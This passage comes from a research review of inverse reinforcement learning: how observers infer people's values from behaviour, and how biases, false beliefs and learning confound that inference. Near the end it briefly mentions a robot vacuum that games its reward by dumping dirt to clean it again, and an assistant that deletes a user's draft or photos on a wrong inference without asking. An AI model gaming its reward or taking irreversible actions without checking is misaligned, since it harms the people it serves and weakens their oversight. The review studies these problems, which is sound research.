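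In practice, comparing two environments that differ only slightly does little to reveal what someone values. If builders close the square on one morning in 50, the woman who dislikes the walk will keep walking 56 per cent of the time and the woman who loves it 58 per cent, so an observer would need thousands of mornings to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the inferred rewards.

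It may also be hard to arrange a second environment, or to be sure the person's values haven't changed. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers observing different experts in different environments, but the experts must all want the same thing. That is more plausible for two pilots landing the same plane than for two people choosing a café.

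Watching someone act as a deadline approaches can sometimes replace watching them in a second environment. Suppose a man goes to evening classes, either because he enjoys them or because he hopes for a promotion. If he is still going in the week before he retires, he probably enjoys them. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour leading up to a known end can identify rewards that stay constant over time. The proof requires that the observer know what the final outcome is worth to the person, and that the person's actions lead to a sufficiently varied mix of states.

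### When beliefs are unknown

In all these cases the observer knows what the person believes about the consequences of each action. Otherwise, the observer has to infer both beliefs and values from the same choices. Sometimes the observer can assume the values and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust mention a study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of their serve affects their chances of winning. The researchers could reasonably assume that the players want to win, but they also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take.

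Even knowing what an agent wants may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system whose goal the observer knows. They assume that the system always takes the action it expects to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it learned. The observer can't see the system's world model, which is its picture of why its actions have those effects.

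One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call tablets and injections. Tablets help 40 per cent of patients and injections help 60 per cent, so the AI chooses injections. Then it has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Two world models that agree on everything the AI has seen so far can disagree about these patients:

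| | Patients helped, at present | With the second drug, world model 1 | With the second drug, world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Injections | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with world model 1 will keep choosing injections, while an AI with world model 2 will switch to tablets.

The models can disagree because only 40 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure. Injections helped all of those patients and tablets helped half. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would have responded if their blood pressure had been good. The AI might therefore expect injections to help anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the new patients, and tablets anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

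If 90 per cent of the original patients had had good blood pressure, and the treatments had worked equally well for them, the observer could have predicted the choice. Injections would help at least 90 per cent of the new patients and tablets at most 55 per cent. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. Seeing the AI in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

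These limits apply even though the observer knows the goal. If the AI has instead learned to pursue something that only correlates with patients' health, the ranges become wider, and they become useless if the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. Someone inferring both goals and beliefs from behaviour is usually in a worse position than this observer.

### Enjoying the work or caring about a partner

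The same kind of ambiguity affects welfare weights. Suppose Dana works in a restaurant kitchen with Eli, who gets 1 unit of reward each time a meal reaches a customer. Dana often delivers meals. She may enjoy delivering them, in which case her own reward is 1 and her λ could be 0. Or she may do it only for Eli, in which case her own reward is 0 and her λ is 1. Either way, a delivery is worth 1 unit to her.

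Watching Dana and Eli for years wouldn't settle the question. What would help is to see her work with Fay, who doesn't care whether meals go out. This table shows how often Dana delivers a meal when the alternative is worth 0 to her and β = 1:

| Dana | Own reward | λ | With Eli | With Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys delivering | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cares about her partner | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
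| A bit of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Enjoys delivering, resents her partner | 2 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

A second partner who valued deliveries as much as Eli does would not help tell the rows apart, since Dana would again deliver 73 per cent of the time in all of them.

This example is easier than most real cases because the observer already knows what Eli and Fay want. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis ask what an observer can learn without knowing anybody's rewards or anybody's λ. In their model, the total reward of person i in a group of n people is

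Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other members' own rewards)

Here rᵢ is what the person wants for themselves. If everyone's λ is −1, the total rewards add up to zero and the group is in pure conflict. If everyone's λ is n − 1, they all want exactly the same thing. Each person follows the softmax rule given how the others behave, which results in an equilibrium where nobody has a reason to change.

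Watching a single group is not enough to determine people's own rewards, even if the observer knows every λ, because potential shaping can change those rewards without changing behaviour. But Dana's partner Eli is part of her environment, since what Eli does affects where her actions lead. Replacing Eli with Fay therefore lets the observer see Dana in a second environment, with a second set of wishes to care about.

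Villin and Dimitrakakis consider n + 1 people who work in groups of n, with each person observed in at least two groups. They prove that if people behave differently enough from one group to the next, the observer can identify every λ exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, which for people who work in pairs means observing three people in all three possible pairs.

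If the observer overestimates Dana's λ, they must underestimate her own reward from deliveries to explain what she does with Eli. Fay doesn't care about deliveries, so when Dana is with Fay, the two errors no longer cancel and the observer's prediction is wrong. In practice it is hard to check whether the groups differ enough, especially if the observer has limited data or doesn't know β.

### Two ways to estimate λ from several groups

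Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods. The direct method takes a possible set of rewards and λs, then calculates the equilibrium for each group and how probable the observed actions are in it. This is slow because it has to find new equilibria for every set it tries.

The other method begins by estimating how people behave, without asking why. It then scores each possible set of rewards by how close that behaviour is to what the rewards would lead people to do:

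P(rewards | behaviour) ∝ P(rewards) × exp(−c × gap)

The number c sets how strictly the observer expects people to act on their rewards. To measure how far people depart from this expectation, the observer can compare what each person does with what the softmax rule predicts, given how the others behave, or calculate how much someone could gain by changing their behaviour. Like Hotz and Miller's shortcut in economics, estimating behaviour first avoids a lot of computation, and it doesn't require people to be in an exact equilibrium.

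The researchers tested both methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. There were four artificial agents, which could form four different groups. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four. The table shows the squared error in the estimates of λ, on a scale where 1 is what random guessing would give:

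| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first, gap from the softmax rule | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Behaviour first, gain from changing behaviour | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL (existing method) | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL (existing method) | not tested | 3.313 |

The best method was about 15 times as accurate with four groups as with one. But the direct method did almost as well with one group, which is surprising if λ can't be identified from one group. The theorem is about what behaviour alone can determine, but a Bayesian method also uses a prior, which can favour the right answer among several that fit equally well. It probably also helped that the agents behaved exactly as the direct method assumes. The direct method was less reliable with four players, where its estimates got worse with more data.

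When the total amount of data is fixed, watching more groups is not always better, because the observer sees less of each one. In the four-player games, which had six agents to choose from, watching five groups already removed much of the ambiguity.

### Helping a chef in the wrong way

The second test was a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked on each shift. One chef wanted to deliver meals, one wanted to cook them, and one wanted to do both. They could help each other by passing ingredients or get in each other's way by blocking the pot. All three were slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0.

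After estimating what the chefs wanted, the researchers replaced one of them with an AI partner. They gave the AI that chef's estimated rewards and set how much weight it put on the remaining chef's estimated rewards, from −8 to 8. If the estimates were right, a higher weight should have made the AI more helpful. They compared the remaining chef's results with those the chef would have achieved with a partner that knew the true rewards.

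With data from all three pairs, the behaviour-first method came close to this ideal at every weight, although its data included no helpful chefs. Its error in the chef's results was 0.025, compared with 0.330 with data from only one pair. MAMQL, also with data from one pair, had an error of 0.450. Increasing the weight in the MAMQL version did not help the other chef, and sometimes made things worse, because it put more weight on a wrong estimate of what that chef wanted.

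The comparison with MAMQL is not entirely fair, because the researchers didn't extend MAMQL to learn from several groups. The version of their own method that saw only one pair is a fairer comparison, and it also did much worse than the version that saw three.

All the demonstrations in both tests came from simulated agents that followed the softmax rule with the same β. The model also gives each agent the same λ towards everybody. Real people care much more about some partners than others, as the slider experiments showed, so if Dana behaves differently with different partners, her λ might have changed. A partner like Fay avoids this problem because she gets nothing from deliveries. Dana's λ towards her makes no difference, so how often Dana delivers directly reveals Dana's own reward. If Fay valued deliveries half as much as Eli does, the observer could no longer separate Dana's own reward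 from how much Dana cares about each partner.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the agents know one another's rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who know each other, but new colleagues often have to guess. If Dana wrongly thinks that Fay loves to see meals go out, she may keep delivering them for Fay's sake, and the observer will conclude that Dana enjoys delivering them.

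## When people plan badly, hold false beliefs or are still learning

Dana's mistake about Fay misleads the observer because the assumed planning model doesn't allow for it. Real people make many such mistakes when they put things off, misjudge risks or try things before they know what they like. The softmax rule allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer the worse they are. If someone makes the same serious mistake every evening, an observer who relies on the rule will take it for a preference.

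In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes he overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night. An AI assistant acting on this conclusion might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

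The observer could try to infer both the planning model and the values from behaviour, instead of assuming a planning model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without further assumptions.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

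The argument begins with the fact that behaviour depends only on the combination of planner and reward function. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. A woman who always goes to the far café may like it and plan perfectly. She may also hate it and plan perversely, always choosing what is worst by her own lights. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

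(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the two women act alike. Watching them in a second environment, which can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, doesn't help here, because a planner that is perverse everywhere behaves like a perfect planner everywhere. The possible cost is large. Whatever the observer does on the woman's behalf, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

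Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. The next step of the argument is that simplicity picks the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. These three explanations are all very short:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
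| Ignores rewards and does what she in fact does | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

Each program needs a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. Any correct explanation also has to produce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these programs.

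The last premise is that the true explanation is much longer, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would include the size of each effect like this.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps, provided that the programming language is reasonable, since someone could design one in which the true explanation happens to have the shortest program. They offer the last premise as a conjecture, and support it by observing that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds about it. But the argument doesn't depend on that premise. The perverse explanation needs only two more minus signs than the true one, so we can't use simplicity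 to determine whether she loves the café or hates it. Measures of complexity that include a program's running time don't solve the problem either.

### What the observer has to add

People nevertheless often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because no observation of behaviour can establish them.

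The most natural assumption is that people are roughly sensible. This rules out the perverse planner, but not the explanation that a person wants to do exactly what she does. It also leaves the difficult cases unresolved. Someone who smokes every day and regrets it may want to smoke, or may want to quit and keep failing, and either is compatible with being roughly sensible.

The observer could also assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which keeps the observer from inventing a new bias for every action. This assumption isn't enough on its own, because a perverse planner can be just as consistent. Shah and colleagues also admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

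A third possibility is to study a person's mistakes in tasks where their goal is obvious, such as a game they are trying to win, and assume they make similar mistakes elsewhere. This seems the most promising of the three, but somebody has to supply the goals. Asking people is an obvious way to get them, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that researchers who misunderstand the biases in people's behaviour or reports would stay wrong about what those people want.

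Some researchers hope to explain biases as the best use of a limited brain in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult in practice and equates our goals with evolution's. It also wouldn't rule out the perverse planner, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and the perfect and perverse planners do the same things.

Evidence about how people reach their decisions is more useful. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent is playing with great confidence, but she stays in. She may want his money and think she will probably win because her cards are so strong. Or she may be attracted to him, believe from his confidence that he holds the winning hand, and want to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation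 behind it reveals her motive. If she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates them from his manner and stays in when they are below one half, she wants him to win.

We might trust a variable called "chance of winning" in a computer program to mean what its name suggests, but brain activity has no labels, so the observer would first have to work out which part of it represents her chances.

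Nobody seriously believes in the perverse planner. The argument shows that part of any answer about what people want comes from the observer's assumptions, but not that we can't know what they want. Those assumptions matter most in cases like the smoker's, where reasonable observers disagree about what is a desire and what is a mistake.

### Giving in to temptation

One approach is to build a few well-documented mistakes into the planning model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is immediately available. In their model, a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + k × d) of its full value, where k is the strength of the bias. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switch to the $100 on day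 30.

The main example is a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice walks past the turning to the nearer branch and heads for the café. Her route takes her past the farther branch, where she stops and eats a doughnut. She should have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a doughnut all along, or kept walking if she wanted the café.

Some made-up numbers show how discounting explains this. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 units to her, the café is worth 9, each step is a minute and k = 1:

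| Option | Value from the start | Value at the door of the farther doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop (4 minutes) | 1.00 | |
| Farther doughnut shop (5 minutes) | 0.83 | 5.00 |
| Café by the short route (6 minutes) | 1.29 | 4.50 |
| Café by a longer route (7 minutes) | 1.13 | |

At the start, Alice ranks the café highest. At the door of the doughnut shop, she can have a doughnut at once and the café is still a minute away, so she chooses the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call someone like Alice naive, because she doesn't foresee that her ranking will change. Their sophisticated agent, Beth, foresees that she would end up eating a doughnut if she took the short route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop.

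An observer who knows that a doughnut is worth 5 units and that k = 1 can now work backwards. Alice preferred the café at the start, so it must be worth more than 7 units to her. She gave in at the door, so the café must be worth less than 10. Beth's detour implies a value between 8 and 10, because if the café were worth more than 10 to her, she could have walked past the doughnuts without giving in. The observer concludes that both women value the café more than the doughnut, although Alice ate a doughnut.

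An observer who uses the softmax rule without discounting can't tell which place Alice prefers. Suppose the café is worth 9 and a doughnut 5, or the other way round, with equal probability, and that β = 1. Alice chose the café over the nearer doughnut shop, then chose a doughnut over the café. Whichever she prefers, one of those choices was a mistake that had a probability of 0.018. After ten identical evenings, the observer still gives each possibility a probability of 0.50. An observer who allows for discounting is 97 per cent sure that she values the café more.

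### False beliefs and short plans

Missing information, as well as temptation, could explain these routes. Alice may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open. Beth may have set out for the noodle shop on her longer route, found it closed and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues let the observer infer beliefs, values, the type of discounting, k and β together by trying a grid of combinations.

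The researchers compared the model's inferences with people's judgements. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen her choose the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In a second experiment, 71 people without this information wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three most plausible explanations of each route matched theirs. Discounting is less plausible in this case because it produces Alice's route only if the values fall within a narrow range, such as 7 to 10, while a false belief produces it with many more values.

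In a third experiment, the walker chose doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 27 of 50 people (54 per cent) agreed, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The result is better evidence that both people and the model were unsure than that either had identified her real preference. The model did differ clearly from one without discounting, which inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

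In 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled another limitation, a lack of foresight. Their paper, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describes agents that plan for a limited time, carry out what they have found, and then plan again. Suppose a woman wants a jewel behind two locked doors and uses her only key on a door that leads nowhere. An observer who expects short plans can recognise this as a failed attempt to get the jewel, whereas one who expects complete plans may conclude that she didn't want it. The researchers inferred goals more accurately this way than with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, including when the agents failed and backtracked.

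### Learning the mistakes from data

All these models work only if a researcher has thought of the right mistake. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, by training a neural network that takes a maze and a set of rewards and returns a policy. They tested two ways around Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. In the first, they trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, they used no true rewards. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. This second method assumes that people are roughly sensible.

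The twelve simulated demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and half of the twelve also chose with softmax noise. The researchers scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measuring what share of the possible true reward this earned. On average, the method with known rewards earned 89.5 per cent and the method without them 86.4 per cent. The same kind of network earned 79.7 per cent when it assumed softmax choice and 67.0 per cent when it assumed perfect choice.

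Shah and colleagues had reservations despite these numbers, because a neural network plans only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact planning calculation and used a perfect demonstrator, the score was 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that had learned from known rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning the biases. Their detailed results support this conclusion only for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner averaged 96 per cent and the learned planner 87. For the six noisy ones, the exact planner averaged 48 per cent and the learned planner 92.

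The researchers also tried learning the planner and the rewards together from scratch. These are the results when the demonstrator was a perfect planner:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly in new mazes | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learns planner and rewards from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learns both, starting from a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
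| Uses an exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted behaviour best learned practically nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, and the one that predicted it worst learned the most. This is partly because several actions are often equally good, so an observer who knows the goal can still guess the wrong step. But the first row is also what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because without an assumption about what counts as good planning, a network can fit behaviour very well with the wrong combination of planner and rewards.

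### How much a wrong model costs

If nobody can build a perfect model of human mistakes, we need to know whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct values. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments and had an observer infer the rewards. When the observer wrongly assumed softmax choice, the results were often worse than keeping the prior.

For example, suppose an observer sees only Alice give in at the door of the doughnut shop. Beforehand, the observer gave a probability of 0.50 to the truth, that she values the café at 9 and a doughnut at 5. That probability falls to 0.018 if the observer ignores discounting, but only to 0.38 if the observer allows for it, because many people who prefer the café would also give in at the door.

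Chan and colleagues found that the observer often needed to know only what kind of bias a person had, not its exact strength. Assuming the wrong degree of short-sightedness usually worked much better than treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy. Even modelling one form of short-sightedness as another helped.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general guarantee that small errors in a model of how people choose cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. They first show that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be almost exactly right about how they choose in every situation and still lead to a huge error in the inferred rewards. To prove this, they imagine a person who follows the softmax rule unless her reward function is of one extreme kind, in which case she strongly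 favours a tiny range of actions around the ones the observer happens to see. An observer who doesn't know this will miss the extreme reward function.

Such a coincidence would be remarkable, so they also looked for conditions that exclude it. The main one, strong log-concavity, roughly means that as an option becomes more valuable, the person never becomes less likely to choose it. In that case

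average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. If the condition holds, halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

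They tested the idea with simulated biases and with a computer game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played it, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The observer had to infer where they were trying to land. Its estimates became more accurate as the researchers gradually moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played. This is reassuring, but the observer's task was easy because it had to infer only one number.

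### Mistakes that no amount of data can correct

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked the stricter question of how a person can differ from the observer's planning model without misleading the observer about which behaviour would be best for that person, or about how all possible policies rank. They assumed that the observer has unlimited data and places no restriction on the reward function.

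| The observer assumes that the person | The best behaviour is still right if | The whole ranking is still right if |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses perfectly | The assumption is exactly true | No guarantee, even if the assumption is true |
| Follows the softmax rule now and expects perfect choices later | The best actions are the person's most frequent ones in every situation | Only β is wrong |
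| Follows the softmax rule now and expects to do so later | No simple condition | Only β is wrong |

The softmax rule is therefore much safer than assuming that people choose perfectly. An error in β only stretches or shrinks all the differences in value, so the ranking stays the same. This holds only in the circumstances where the observer watched the person, though, and an error in β can still make predictions wrong if the far café moves.

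None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the true one is 0.99. Potential shaping with 0.9 doesn't change the behaviour that the observer's model predicts, so the observer can't distinguish the shaped rewards from the original ones. But with the true discount factor, the shaping terms no longer cancel out, and the effect is the same as subtracting 0.09 × h from the reward for entering each state, where h is the state's potential. Since h can be as large as you like, the best behaviour under the inferred rewards may be completely different from the best behaviour under the true ones. This is a serious problem because researchers often choose the discount factor for convenience.

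An observer may not mind getting the ranking slightly wrong, so Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

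They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the ordinary distance between reward values. If the café is worth 0.01 and a doughnut 0, swapping those values gives a distance of only 0.014 but reverses the best choice. If the doughnut stays at 0 and the café's value rises from 1 to 100, the distance is 99 but the best choice is the same. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

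The two groups disagree less than it may seem, because Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for every reward function the observer might consider, while Hong and colleagues study ordinary biases and a few unknown numbers. A better model of people is likely to help an observer who already knows a lot about what they might want, but it may not help one who knows almost nothing. That observer could predict people's behavior well and still be wrong about what they want.

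### Irrational people can be easier to read

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knows exactly how somebody is irrational can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In their random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had this effect at some strength. Softmax noise was one of them, because a perfect chooser reveals only the order of her preferences, not their strength.

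Their driving example shows how a bias can make preferences easier to infer. A driver approaches two cars in the next lane, and an observer wants to know how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whatever her preference. If she plans only three steps ahead, she merges when she cares little about speed, but otherwise goes off the road as she starts to overtake. There were four possible preferences, and after watching the far-sighted driver the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 0.25, which is no better than guessing. After watching the short-sighted driver, the probability was typically about 0.50.

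Strong biases often made inference harder, though. Irrationality can help an observer who knows the person's bias, and in these tests the observer could know it exactly because all the people were simulated. The same short-sighted driver would mislead an observer who assumed that she planned far ahead.

### People who are still learning

In the models so far, the person has fixed habits. But someone who has just joined a film service may watch comedies, documentaries and thrillers before finding out that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are reasonable, but they don't reflect what she will turn out to enjoy.

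In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person without seeing how much she enjoyed each film. They consider two assumptions about how she learns.

The weaker assumption is that she is a no-regret learner. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not making the best choice every time, and the assumption means that her average regret per choice falls towards zero. An observer can then simply guess that whatever she chose last is best. The total loss from acting on these guesses is at most her own regret plus the loss from one choice. If she faces several situations, the observer applies the rule to each one separately, and the extra loss is that of one choice per situation.

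However, the researchers prove that no method is guaranteed to find out how much she likes the alternatives. Once she has settled on thrillers, she behaves the same way whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

The stronger assumption is that she follows the softmax rule using her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer must know β and fix the total of all the rewards, since adding the same amount to each would not change how likely she is to make each choice. The observer can then count how often she made each choice and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error becomes small over time, because her early experiments make up less and less of the record.

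This can take a long time. Suppose thrillers are worth 2 units more to her than comedies and β = 1. She chooses at random for the first 20 evenings, before she learns her preference, and then chooses thrillers 88 per cent of the time. After 40 evenings, she will have chosen thrillers about 69 per cent of the time on average, so the observer will estimate the difference at 0.8 units. After 400 evenings, the estimate will be 1.8. Leaving out the first 20 evenings would give the right answer much sooner, but the observer would need to know when she stopped experimenting.

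The guarantees also require that her tastes stay the same while she learns. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that an observer of a softmax learner can also match her eventual choice probabilities efficiently, which would guarantee good recommendations.

### Several people, none of them expert

Sometimes the observer can watch many people who want the same thing but all act imperfectly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) need only a limit on how much reward each person loses compared with the best possible behaviour, not a model of the person's mistakes. For each person, they find every reward function under which the loss stays within that limit, then keep only the functions found for everyone.

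Suppose there are two ways to do a job, A and B, and A is better, but an observer doesn't know this. One worker uses A 90 per cent of the time, and the observer knows that she loses at most 0.02 units on average compared with always using the better method. If B were better by g units, she would lose 0.9 × g, so B can be better by at most 0.022. If A is better by g, she loses 0.1 × g, so A can be better by up to 0.2. A second worker always uses B, and the observer knows that this worker loses at most 0.1, so A can be better by at most 0.1. Observing the second worker therefore narrows the range, even though she is worse at the job.

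Kim and colleagues prove that adding people can only shrink the set of possible reward functions, and that the set keeps the true one as long as the limit on each person's loss is correct. They also give two conditions under which no remaining reward function makes the truly best behaviour look much worse than something else. The first is that some mixture of the observed people's behaviour comes close to the best behaviour, and the limits on their losses are small. The second, which doesn't require anybody to be nearly optimal, is that every seriously wrong reward function is ruled out by somebody's behaviour. This works only if that person's limit is close to their actual loss.

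Maximum entropy tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even if they do it badly, and this method avoids that weakness. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which their method's error becomes arbitrarily small, while maximum entropy and a method that ranks people by skill both keep a large error. But limits on how much people lose cannot rule out that A and B are equally good, because then nobody loses anything, whichever they choose. The observer needs some further principle to choose among the rewards that remain possible.

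The manager also has to set the limits, and if one is too low, the method may discard the true reward function. The limits are normative assumptions too, expressed as numbers, because a manager who can say how far each worker falls short already knows something about what the work is for.

### Signs that the planning model is wrong

A good fit is weak evidence for a planning model, because rewards built from log-probabilities let the softmax rule fit almost any behaviour. A test therefore has to restrict the possible reward functions, or change the circumstances and see whether the same values still work. Several patterns are worth looking for:

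| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same costly "mistake" keeps happening | A systematic bias, or a reward the observer has left out | Add both as candidates and compare how probable they make the behaviour |
| She changes her mind as an option gets closer | Hyperbolic discounting | Infer k together with her values, and allow for both naive and sophisticated planning |
| She turns back or changes course when she arrives somewhere | A false belief | Find out what she knew, or tell her the facts and watch again |
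| Early and late choices imply different values | She is learning, or her tastes have changed | Give the later choices more weight, and check whether the estimates settle |
| The best-fitting β is low even for easy choices | Missing options, or a motive such as reputation | Ask what else she considered, and add the motive to the model |
| A slightly different discount factor reverses the conclusion | The data don't settle the question | Measure her discounting separately, and report the range of conclusions |
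| The model predicts her well, but she objects to what it recommends | The wrong division between values and mistakes | Use tasks with known goals, or evidence about how she decides |

Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong list of the person's options, such as one that leaves some out, can in some cases have catastrophic effects on the inferred rewards.

The same behaviour can also have more than one possible cause. If Beth takes the long way to the café, she may be avoiding the doughnuts on the short way, or hoping for noodles from a shop she doesn't know is closed. Telling her that the shop is closed would help to show which. If she still takes the long way, the false belief can't be the reason. If she takes the short way and walks past the doughnuts, temptation probably wasn't the reason.

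## Using inferred values to guide AI systems

A researcher can watch Beth for months before deciding why she takes the long way to the café, but an AI assistant may have to help her much sooner. Engineers have mostly avoided having to infer what people value by writing down an objective and building a machine to pursue it, but this goes badly if the objective is slightly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so gets the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

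In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, who first posed the problem of inferring rewards for machine learning, proposes three principles for machines. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of evidence about them should be what people do.

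Uncertainty about what a person wants gives a machine a reason to check before it acts. Suppose Beth's assistant estimates an 80 per cent chance that she wants it to delete a folder of old photos. Deleting them is worth 10 units to her if she does and −50 if she doesn't, and answering a question takes time she values at 1 unit. Deleting the photos without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 units on average. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so the assistant asks. A machine that was certain of its objective would have no reason to ask. Russell argues in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that this uncertainty makes machines more deferential and easier to control.

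The protection lasts only while the assistant is uncertain. With these numbers, the assistant stops asking once it is more than 98 per cent sure. The observer who ignored hyperbolic discounting was 98.2 per cent sure that Alice preferred doughnuts after seeing her give in once. An assistant with the wrong planning model can therefore stop asking when it is wrong about what the person wants.

### When the person knows the robot is watching

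The simplest way to apply Russell's principles would be to have a robot watch a person, infer her reward function and then maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, see two flaws in this. The first is that the robot could adopt her reward function as its own. If it watches her make coffee, it should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of maximising her reward.

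The second flaw is that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes she acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot to make it. She would teach it better by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare coffee is, and letting it try.

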